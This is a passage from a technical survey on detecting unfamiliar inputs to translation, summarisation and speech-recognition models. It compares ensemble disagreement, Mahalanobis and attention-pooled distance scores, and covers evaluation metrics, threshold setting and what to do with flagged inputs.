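This fits the pattern of gains, which were small on Reddit comments. However, Fathullah and colleagues plotted total uncertainty only for news and medical text, and the gains in the table come from mutual information. Length also can't be the only reason Wikipedia articles were so hard for the English-to-German ensemble, because the English-to-Russian ensemble detected the same articles with an AUROC of 60%. If length is the main cause, correcting the ensemble's scores for length could provide much of the benefit more easily. Fathullah and colleagues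 leave a full explanation to future research.

The student is trained on the members' disagreement only for training sentences, where they mostly agree, so its predictions may not match their disagreement on unfamiliar sentences. None of the tests used sentences in the wrong language, so it is unknown how the student scores a French sentence that the members would copy rather than translate.

### Measuring the distance to the training data

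A distance score uses the model's internal representation of an input instead of disagreement. The encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in a standard small Transformer). Inputs that the model treats as similar tend to have similar vectors. Computing the score takes four steps.

1. Run the encoder on a large sample of training inputs.
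2. Average the token vectors of each input, so that every input becomes one vector: $z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $L$ is now the length of the input.
3. Fit a Gaussian to these averages by computing their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
4. For a new input, compute $z$ in the same way and return the squared Mahalanobis distance $(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.

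The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, both with a mean of 0. Across the training inputs, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5, and the two vary independently. An input at (2, 0) then has a squared distance of 1, which is ordinary. An input at (0, 2) is just as far from the centre in a straight line, but its squared distance is 16, because training inputs almost never lie that far out in that direction.

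No network needs training for this. The sample must contain more inputs than the vectors have numbers, or the matrix has no inverse.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the method on an English-to-French Transformer, using 100,000 training sentences to fit the Gaussian. They also tried a relative distance, which subtracts the input's distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. An input then scores high only if it is closer to general text than to the training data. The baseline is perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens of its own output. The table gives AUROC.

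| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 63.3% | 66.8% | 94.3% |
| Koran | 65.7% | 73.7% | 95.7% |
| Film subtitles | 35.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Software and IT text | 34.3% | 82.8% | 95.9% |
| Medical text | 36.3% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| Legal text | 39.2% | 51.1% | 38.9% |

The plain distance is much better than perplexity on some of these texts and only slightly better on others. Most of the good results come from the relative version, which also needs a sample of background text.

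Every method failed to detect legal text as out-of-distribution. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal text also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model also translated legal text better than any of the other unfamiliar domains, so accepting it did little harm.

They report that an ensemble baseline did worse than their methods, and argue that running several models isn't feasible in practice.

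### A direct comparison with ensembles

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared distances with ensembles in more detail. They fine-tuned five copies of mBART for English to German and five for English to Russian, and computed fourteen uncertainty scores from each ensemble. The table compares the best of the fourteen, chosen separately for each test, with the Mahalanobis distance computed from one model's encoder.

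| OOD input | En-De best ensemble score | En-De distance | En-Ru best ensemble score | En-Ru distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled English | 77% | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| French | 86% | 92% | 88% | 74% |
| Spoken-English transcripts | 97% | 100% | 97% | 86% |
| Reddit comments | 66% | 75% | 81% | 72% |

For English to German, the distance scored higher than the best ensemble score on every test, even though choosing that ensemble score after seeing the results favours the ensemble. For English to Russian, it scored 9 to 14 points lower on three of the four tests. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it as performing slightly lower there on French and Reddit. They also write that it beat all the ensemble scores on the transcripts, but their figures contradict this. A variant that first reduces the number of dimensions reached 100% on those transcripts, but only 63% on French.

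The ensemble's best English-to-Russian scores in those tests all came from measures of total uncertainty rather than disagreement. A single model's sequence probability reached 88%, 87%, 97% and 79% on the same four inputs, so the four extra models added almost nothing.

We also have reason to doubt some of the ensemble figures. With token-level averaging, mutual information, EPKL and RMI have identical AUROCs, to two decimals, in all eight translation tests. This could happen if the fine-tuned members hardly differed, because the three scores would then rank inputs in nearly the same order. But token-level and sequence-level averaging should then nearly agree too, and they don't. On shuffled English given to the English-to-Russian models, mutual information had an AUROC of 82% with one and 35% with the other. The calculation may contain a mistake, which would make the comparison weaker evidence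 against ensembles than it appears.

The transcripts were probably an easy test for a distance score as well. The published examples are entirely in capital letters, unlike ordinary news, so the encoder may have reacted to the capitals instead of the spoken style.

Small choices in the method matter too. On the English-to-Russian transcripts, averaging the vectors from the encoder's last layer gave an AUROC of 86%, while taking the largest value in each dimension after averaging over all layers gave 13%. Someone who tried only one of these methods could easily draw the wrong conclusion about distance-based detectors in general.

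The results were more consistent on text summarisation, which Vazhentsev and colleagues tested by pairing four kinds of document with each other and with shuffled text. The encoder distance had an AUROC between 87% and 100% in all 16 tests, while the ensembles' mutual information sometimes did far worse than chance.

Scoring inputs by encoder distance is much faster than running an ensemble. In the English-to-German test with shuffled text, one model took 834 seconds to translate the test set, and the ensemble took 9,533 seconds. That is eleven times as long for five models, so a better implementation could probably narrow the gap. Scoring the same inputs by encoder distance took 152 seconds, almost all of it spent running the model. Vazhentsev and colleagues call this an additional overhead of 18% to 20%, but their timings show that it is the total, about 18% of the time one model needs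 to translate. A system that translates the input anyway has already run the encoder, so the only extra work is the distance calculation, which took about 2 seconds.

### Replacing the average with attention

Averaging the token vectors can hide what is unusual about an input. Suppose every familiar input has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar input has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so any distance computed from the average is the same for both.

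Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. The detector learns a set of vectors $w_1, \dots, w_J$, called heads. Head $j$ reduces an input to one number:

$$s_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,(w_j \cdot h_i), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot h_{i'}}}$$

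Tokens that point in the same direction as $w_j$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. The program computes the same number for all the training tokens pooled together and squares the difference between the two. The distance is the sum of these squares over all the heads. If $\beta$ is 0, every token gets the same weight, and with one head per dimension the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance.

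In the example, a single head $w = (1, 1)$ with $\beta = 1$ separates the two inputs even though they have the same average. The familiar input's tokens give products of 2 and −2, with weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so $s$ is 1.93. The pooled training tokens give the same value, so the distance is 0. Both tokens of the unfamiliar input give a product of 0, so $s$ is 0 and the squared distance is 3.7.

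Training adjusts the heads to keep the distances of training inputs small, and does not change the translation model. A penalty keeps the heads from shrinking to zero, since that would make the distances small for every input.

Detection worked much better for summarisation than for translation. For a summariser trained on BBC articles (the XSUM dataset), Hofmann and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best baseline, another detector that uses the encoder's vectors. For an English-to-French translation model trained on the WMT15 dataset, the best mean FPR95 was 70.37%, compared with 77.08% for perplexity, so the detector still accepts about 70% of OOD inputs on average. Input length may explain part of the difference, since the summariser reads whole documents and the translator reads single sentences.

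The translation FPR95 also varied widely around its average. It was 26% on IT text, 88% on legal text and 94% on newstest2014. Malinin and Gales used newstest2014, which is ordinary news, as in-distribution data, so a detector arguably should accept it.

Entropy, one of the baselines, had a lower FPR95 than AP-OOD on four of the eight translation test sets, including the Koran (55% for entropy and 80% for AP-OOD). Hofmann and colleagues compute both entropy and perplexity from a single trained model, although they credit the entropy baseline to Malinin and Gales, which might suggest an ensemble. None of their baselines is an ensemble, so their results don't show that AP-OOD beats ensemble disagreement.

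In the "unsupervised" setting, the heads learn only from familiar inputs, but the researchers still used outliers for tuning. They chose the $\beta$ and the number of heads that best detected a separate set of outliers. When the training itself included 100,000 outliers, the mean FPR95 for translation fell to about 49%.

Results from different papers are also hard to combine. On IT text, perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% in Ren and colleagues' tests and 91.3% in Hofmann and colleagues', although both trained the same size of Transformer on the same English-French data. The models differed in training length, among other things. Since perplexity's AUROC differed by 57 points between such similar set-ups, a method's results on one set-up are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

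Attention pooling takes longer than a plain distance, but both are fast compared with writing a summary. For a batch of 32 documents of 512 tokens, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance 0.5, while the summariser's encoder took 28 milliseconds and writing the summaries took 35 seconds. A detector that uses only the encoder can save nearly all of that time by rejecting an input before the model writes anything. The 70.37% for translation came from a detector that uses the output's vectors, so the model has to write the translation first. With the encoder's vectors alone, the figure was 75.25%.

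### Inputs that every member copies

A distance score can catch an input that all the ensemble members copy. The score uses the encoder's representation of the sentence, which the model computes before it generates any output, so the score doesn't depend on whether the output is a copy or on how confident the model is.

In an example from Vazhentsev and colleagues, their English-to-German system copied the French sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti" word for word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty based on the output's probability was 0.05 and the encoder distance was 0.97. For a scrambled English sentence that the model also copied, the values were 0.17 and 0.94. These examples show that a distance can flag a confident copy, but they don't prove that the ensemble would have missed it, because the researchers don't state whether all five members copied the sentences.

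The distance will also miss some copies. Its AUROC for French with the English-to-Russian system was 74%, so many French sentences had fairly normal distances. Because mBART is multilingual, its encoder may place French close to English.

It will also miss copies of ordinary English sentences, because nothing about the input is unusual. The copy check covers that case.

Stock phrases cause a similar problem. Ren and colleagues found that their summariser, trained on BBC articles, often answered CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Ensemble members that had all learned this phrase would agree on it. A distance computed from the output's vectors detected the CNN articles with an AUROC of 94.4%, while perplexity reached only 42.4%.

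The hardest case was a familiar-looking sentence with one technical term that every ensemble member mistranslated. A plain average probably dilutes one odd token among twenty normal ones. Attention pooling might do better, but these studies didn't test it on such sentences.

Distance is a weak guide to the quality of a particular translation. In tests by Ren and colleagues on familiar text, perplexity correlated with translation quality about twice as strongly as the relative distance did. They therefore combined the two by ranking all inputs on each score and adding the percentiles, so an input at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 40th for distance gets 130. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text, the rank correlation with translation quality was 0.36 for the combination and 0.29 for perplexity alone. A builder could add the percentile of an ensemble's disagreement score in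 the same way.

### What each detector costs

The table compares a full ensemble of five translation models with the two options that use less compute. Training compute is shown as a multiple of the compute needed to train one model.

| | Full ensemble | Distilled student | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 for separate runs, 1.5 for snapshots | About 2, including a snapshot teacher | None for the plain distance, only an encoder pass over a sample of training inputs |
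| Run time | At least five models' work on every input | About one model's work, plus sampling from its output | One encoder pass, or almost nothing extra if the system translates anyway |
| Access needed | Every member's token probabilities, or only its text for text comparison | The training data and every member's logits | The model's internal vectors and a sample of familiar inputs |
| Known failures | Copied sentences and other shared mistakes | Worse than chance on Wikipedia articles (English to German); untested on copied sentences | Legal text, French with the English-to-Russian system, and copies of ordinary English |

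The choice of detector may depend on access to the model before compute becomes a concern. An interface that returns only text rules out both the student and the usual distance score, though a company could still compute distances with a separate, openly available encoder. These distances would show whether an input differs from the company's usual texts, but not whether it is unfamiliar to the translation model.

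Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data of large language models are often secret and so broad that it is unclear what should count as in-distribution. They tested AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training data. AP-OOD's mean AUROC was 86.7%, compared with 77.6% for perplexity. None of these four studies tested a distance score or a distilled student on a speech recogniser.

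## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Every detector described so far returns a score. To turn that score into an action, the builder sets a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. The builder has to decide what a flag should mean before choosing the threshold.

### Unfamiliar inputs or bad outputs

An alarm can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the output is probably wrong. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales use the prediction-rejection ratio to measure how well a score detects bad outputs.

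They sort the outputs from most to least uncertain, replace them in that order with human translations or transcripts, and track the average error of the whole set. A random order reduces the error along a straight line on average. The ideal order replaces the worst outputs first. The ratio compares the detector with both:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the random line and the detector's curve}}{\text{area between the random line and the ideal curve}}$$

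Suppose four transcripts have word error rates of 60%, 20%, 0% and 0%. The detector ranks the transcript with the 20% error rate as most uncertain and the one with the 60% error rate second. The table shows the average error rate after each replacement.

| Transcripts replaced | Random order | Ideal order | Detector's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
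| 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ideal order is below the random line by 10, 10 and 5 points, or 25 in total. The detector is below it by 0, 10 and 5 points, or 15 in total, so its ratio is 15/25, or 60%. A negative ratio means the score tends to pick out good outputs.

For English news translated into German, total uncertainty had a ratio of 45.8% and RMI had 28.9%, but RMI was far better at detecting French input. A score chosen for one purpose may therefore work badly for the other.

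Much of the advantage of total uncertainty comes from how Malinin and Gales estimated it. The 45.8% came from the joint-sequence estimate, which scores the translation the system wrote. The chain-rule estimate, which also accounts for alternative translations, reached only 28.1%, slightly less than RMI.

The gap between the two scores was also smaller on unfamiliar text in a further test, where Malinin and Gales generated the translations with sequence-level averaging. For translation into German, total uncertainty had a ratio of 46.6% and RMI 30.4% on news, compared with 45.5% and 38.9% on medical text. For medical text translated into French, the ratios were almost equal, at 40.1% and 39.9%.

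Even a perfect ranking helps less in translation than in speech recognition. Most transcripts of read English have few errors and a few have many, so replacing those few removes much of the total error. BLEU scores are spread more evenly across sentences, so replacing a few translations hardly changes the average.

### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs because they measure something else, and that small changes to the scores will not fix this.

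An uncertainty score measures how uncertain a classifier is about an input's label, so it can be high for a familiar photograph that shows two objects and low for an unfamiliar one. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that had several valid labels with unfamiliar photographs, the uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. For sentence pairs from two other collections, the FPR95 was above 95% on one collection and above 92% on the other, compared with 95% for a random score.

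A distance score measures how far the model's internal features for an input are from those of the training inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

In other cases the features do contain the difference, but the distance mixes it with irrelevant features. For classifiers of everyday photographs, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others, and choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images.

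Li and colleagues make a separate argument against ensembles. Unlimited familiar training data would eliminate uncertainty about the model's weights, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so even a perfect measure of this knowledge uncertainty would fail to detect them. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.

They would prefer a score that estimates the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Suppose each input is a single number, and that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A distance score treats inputs at 2 and −2 alike because they are equally far from the familiar centre. But an input at 2 is 7.4 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar one.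 Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs.

The argument is correct that these scores come with no guarantee, and the confidently copied French sentence is the kind of failure it predicts. A score is still useful if it is usually higher on the unfamiliar inputs that a system actually receives, as RMI was on shuffled English, and a builder can test whether it is. Li and colleagues tested classifiers, so their experiments don't show how often the scores fail for models that produce translations or transcripts.

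The claim that more data makes ensembles worse also has less support for translation. The experiment behind it trained one linear layer on features from a fixed network, and data can determine the weights of one layer far more easily than those of a whole translation model. Malinin and Gales trained their English-to-French ensemble on far more data than their English-to-German one, and it was better at detecting every kind of unfamiliar text except German. The comparison is imperfect because the target languages differ.

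A builder can also move closer to the score that Li and colleagues want by using the relative distance that Ren and colleagues tested. Apart from a constant, this distance equals twice the logarithm of the ratio of two probability densities, one fitted to general web text and the other to the training data. The ratio is useful only if the general text resembles the unfamiliar inputs that the model receives. Li and colleagues tested a relative distance and found that it didn't solve the problem, but their version used only familiar data.

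### Choosing what counts as familiar

The test set newstest2014 is in-distribution in some papers and OOD in others. Malinin and Gales, whose training data included news, treated it as in-distribution. Ren et al. and Hofmann et al. treated it as OOD, although they trained their English-to-French models on a collection from the same series of translation competitions as the test set.

Either choice is defensible, because the training data contain news but a set of articles from one year can still differ from the training mixture. Ren and colleagues' relative distance separated newstest2014 from familiar text with an AUROC of 79.8%. They count this as successful detection, but under Malinin and Gales's definition the same high scores would be false alarms.

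A detector's average result depends on which test sets are included. Hofmann and colleagues' translation detector has a mean FPR95 of 70.37% across eight test sets. The mean falls to 67.0% without newstest2014, and to 61.3% if their two sets of news discussions are also left out.

The choice of test sets also changes comparisons between detectors. Over all eight sets, the mean FPR95 was 77.1% for perplexity and 77.9% for entropy, so the two look equally good. But perplexity is clearly better on the five sets that aren't news, at 69.9% against 76.7%, while entropy is better on the three news sets, at 79.9% against 89.1%.

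AUROC and FPR95 depend on the in-distribution set as much as on the OOD sets. If newstest2014 scores higher than ordinary training text, using it as the in-distribution set makes every other kind of text harder to detect. Results from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same model and the same test sets.

Hofmann and colleagues define an input as OOD if its probability under the training distribution is below a limit $\epsilon$. Under this definition, it is still unclear whether newstest2014 is OOD, because nobody knows that probability exactly and the tester chooses $\epsilon$. For a working system, it makes more sense to start from the inputs the system is meant to handle. If it translates news well and its users send news, news should count as familiar, even if it is labelled OOD in a published benchmark.

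### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. Collect inputs of the kind the system should accept, leaving out anything the models trained on. Members may agree more on sentences they have already seen, which would make the threshold too low.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs that the system may flag.
3. Score the familiar inputs and set the threshold to match. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it should lie just above 95% of the scores.
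4. Test the detector on several kinds of unfamiliar input that had no influence on the choice of score, temperature or other settings.
5. Report the share of inputs caught for each kind, and report both false alarms and misses by input length.
6. Test known shared failures, such as copied sentences and stock phrases, as a separate group, because an overall average can hide them.
7. Repeat the procedure after any change to the models, and whenever the incoming inputs change.

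The number of familiar inputs determines how precise the threshold is. If the chosen rate is $a$ and the builder has $n$ familiar inputs, the standard error of the actual rate is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With a chosen rate of 5% and only 100 inputs, the actual rate could easily be from 1% to 9%. With 3,000 inputs, it would probably be between 4.2% and 5.8%. Lower rates need more data because the threshold depends on fewer scores. For example, a threshold set for a rate of 0.5% on 1,000 inputs depends on the five highest scores.

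Tuning a detector on unfamiliar inputs can give a misleading picture of how well it works. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". It classified bottles and cans as OOD, since these resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. New test sets reduce this problem but do not remove it. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well results on chosen datasets predict detection in general, because most plausible OOD inputs remain untested.

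A detector can have an acceptable average false-alarm rate and still flag too many short familiar inputs. Suppose one-sixth of the familiar inputs are short, and the detector flags 25% of those but only 1% of the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is then 5%, as planned. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths would fix the high rate on short inputs, provided that each range has enough familiar inputs.

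### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a translation service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and the FPR95 is 70.37%, the average over the eight translation test sets.

The service flags 5% of the 99,000 familiar inputs, which is 4,950. It accepts 70.37% of the 1,000 OOD inputs, so it misses about 704 and flags about 296. Only 5.6% of the roughly 5,246 flagged inputs are OOD.

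In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and the false-alarm rate is $a$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

The table shows how this changes with the number of OOD inputs. The last column is for a hypothetical detector that catches every OOD input at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

| OOD inputs per 100,000 | Familiar inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Correct alarms | Correct alarms if all OOD inputs are caught |
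|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,995 | 30 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 4,950 | 296 | 5.6% | 16.8% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 2,963 | 39.7% | 69.0% |

When OOD inputs are rare, a better score can't solve the problem by itself. With 1,000 OOD inputs and 99,000 familiar ones, a detector that caught every OOD input but also flagged 5% of the familiar ones would be wrong in five out of six alarms. The builder has to lower the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 296 OOD inputs, it could flag only 296 familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Moving the threshold that far would also reduce the number of OOD inputs it catches, and FPR95 doesn't show by how much, so the builder has to measure detection at the false-alarm rate the system will use.

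The detector still has some use even though most of its alarms are false. A person checking random inputs would find an OOD one 1% of the time, compared with 5.6% when checking only flagged inputs. Some false alarms may also be useful because they flag bad translations of familiar inputs.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to how the inputs have changed. This detector would flag 5.0% of inputs if none were OOD, 5.2% if 1% were and 7.5% if 10% were. A change in the familiar inputs could cause an equally large rise. To find out what has changed, someone has to look at a random sample of inputs, including accepted ones. That sample is also the only way to find the shared failures the detector misses in use.

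### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response is to abstain, which means returning no output. In practice, the system could hide the text or switch off the translation feature. Ren and colleagues use the term "selective generation" for abstaining on inputs that are likely to produce a poor output. They evaluate it by removing the worst-scoring share of inputs, averaging the quality of the remaining outputs, and repeating this for every possible share.

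In a test on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sentences, the relative distance beat perplexity only when the system refused more than 65% of the inputs, which few services could do. At lower refusal rates, perplexity was better at keeping the good translations. Combining the two scores worked better than either alone at almost every rate. The combined score removed the Koran, Reddit comments and film subtitles first, and these were the worst translated. It kept the well-translated legal text almost as long as familiar text.

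Selective translation depends on a good estimate of quality, but models often assign low probabilities to good translations. If two words are equally correct, the softmax can give each a probability of at most 0.5, so a perfect sentence with ten such choices has a probability below 0.001. In *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, Dinh and Niehues (2026) add a second output layer that scores each word independently, so several correct words can all score close to 1. They train the layer on the model's ordinary training data, without human quality ratings.

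For English-to-German translations by a standard Transformer, the new layer raised the correlation between the model's score and translation quality from 0.20 to 0.59. COMET Kiwi, a separate model trained on human quality ratings, reached 0.72, but the comparison may favour it because the quality scores came from a related model. On biomedical translations rated by people, the new layer generally did better than COMET Kiwi, which suggests that a trained quality estimator can also be less reliable on unfamiliar text. Dinh and Niehues did not measure how much quality improves when a system abstains, or compare their layer with ensemble disagreement.

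In the 2026 study of Dutch children, a strict rule accepted a transcript of dialogue only if two recognisers agreed and a language model judged it reliable. The rule accepted 40.5% of the dialogue utterances, and 2.6% of those accepted contained errors. Someone has to transcribe the other 59.5%, or the system loses them. Such a rule may also reject more utterances from speakers whose accents the recognisers handle badly, so a builder should compare false-alarm rates between groups of speakers.

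Sending flagged inputs to a person avoids losing them, but checking them takes time. At two minutes each, the 5,246 alarms in the example would take 175 hours, and the person would find 296 OOD inputs. The builder can choose a false-alarm rate that fits the time available. A team that can check 500 inputs out of every 100,000 needs a false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

Marking the doubtful words in a transcript can make it faster to check. Malinin and Gales measured how well different scores identify wrong words, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the marked words are wrong as the system marks more. For clean speech, random marking would score 3.8%. The ensemble's probability for each chosen token scored 36.3%, and disagreement, measured by RMI for each token, scored 27.6%. A system could therefore use disagreement to choose which recordings need checking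 and token probabilities to mark the doubtful words in them.

A second system can handle some alarms without human review. If a language identifier classifies a flagged sentence as French, the service can pass it to a French-to-German model. If a clip contains no speech, the service can return an empty transcript. This works only when another check shows why the input is unusual, because a disagreement score doesn't distinguish French from shuffled English. The second system also needs its own test on flagged inputs.
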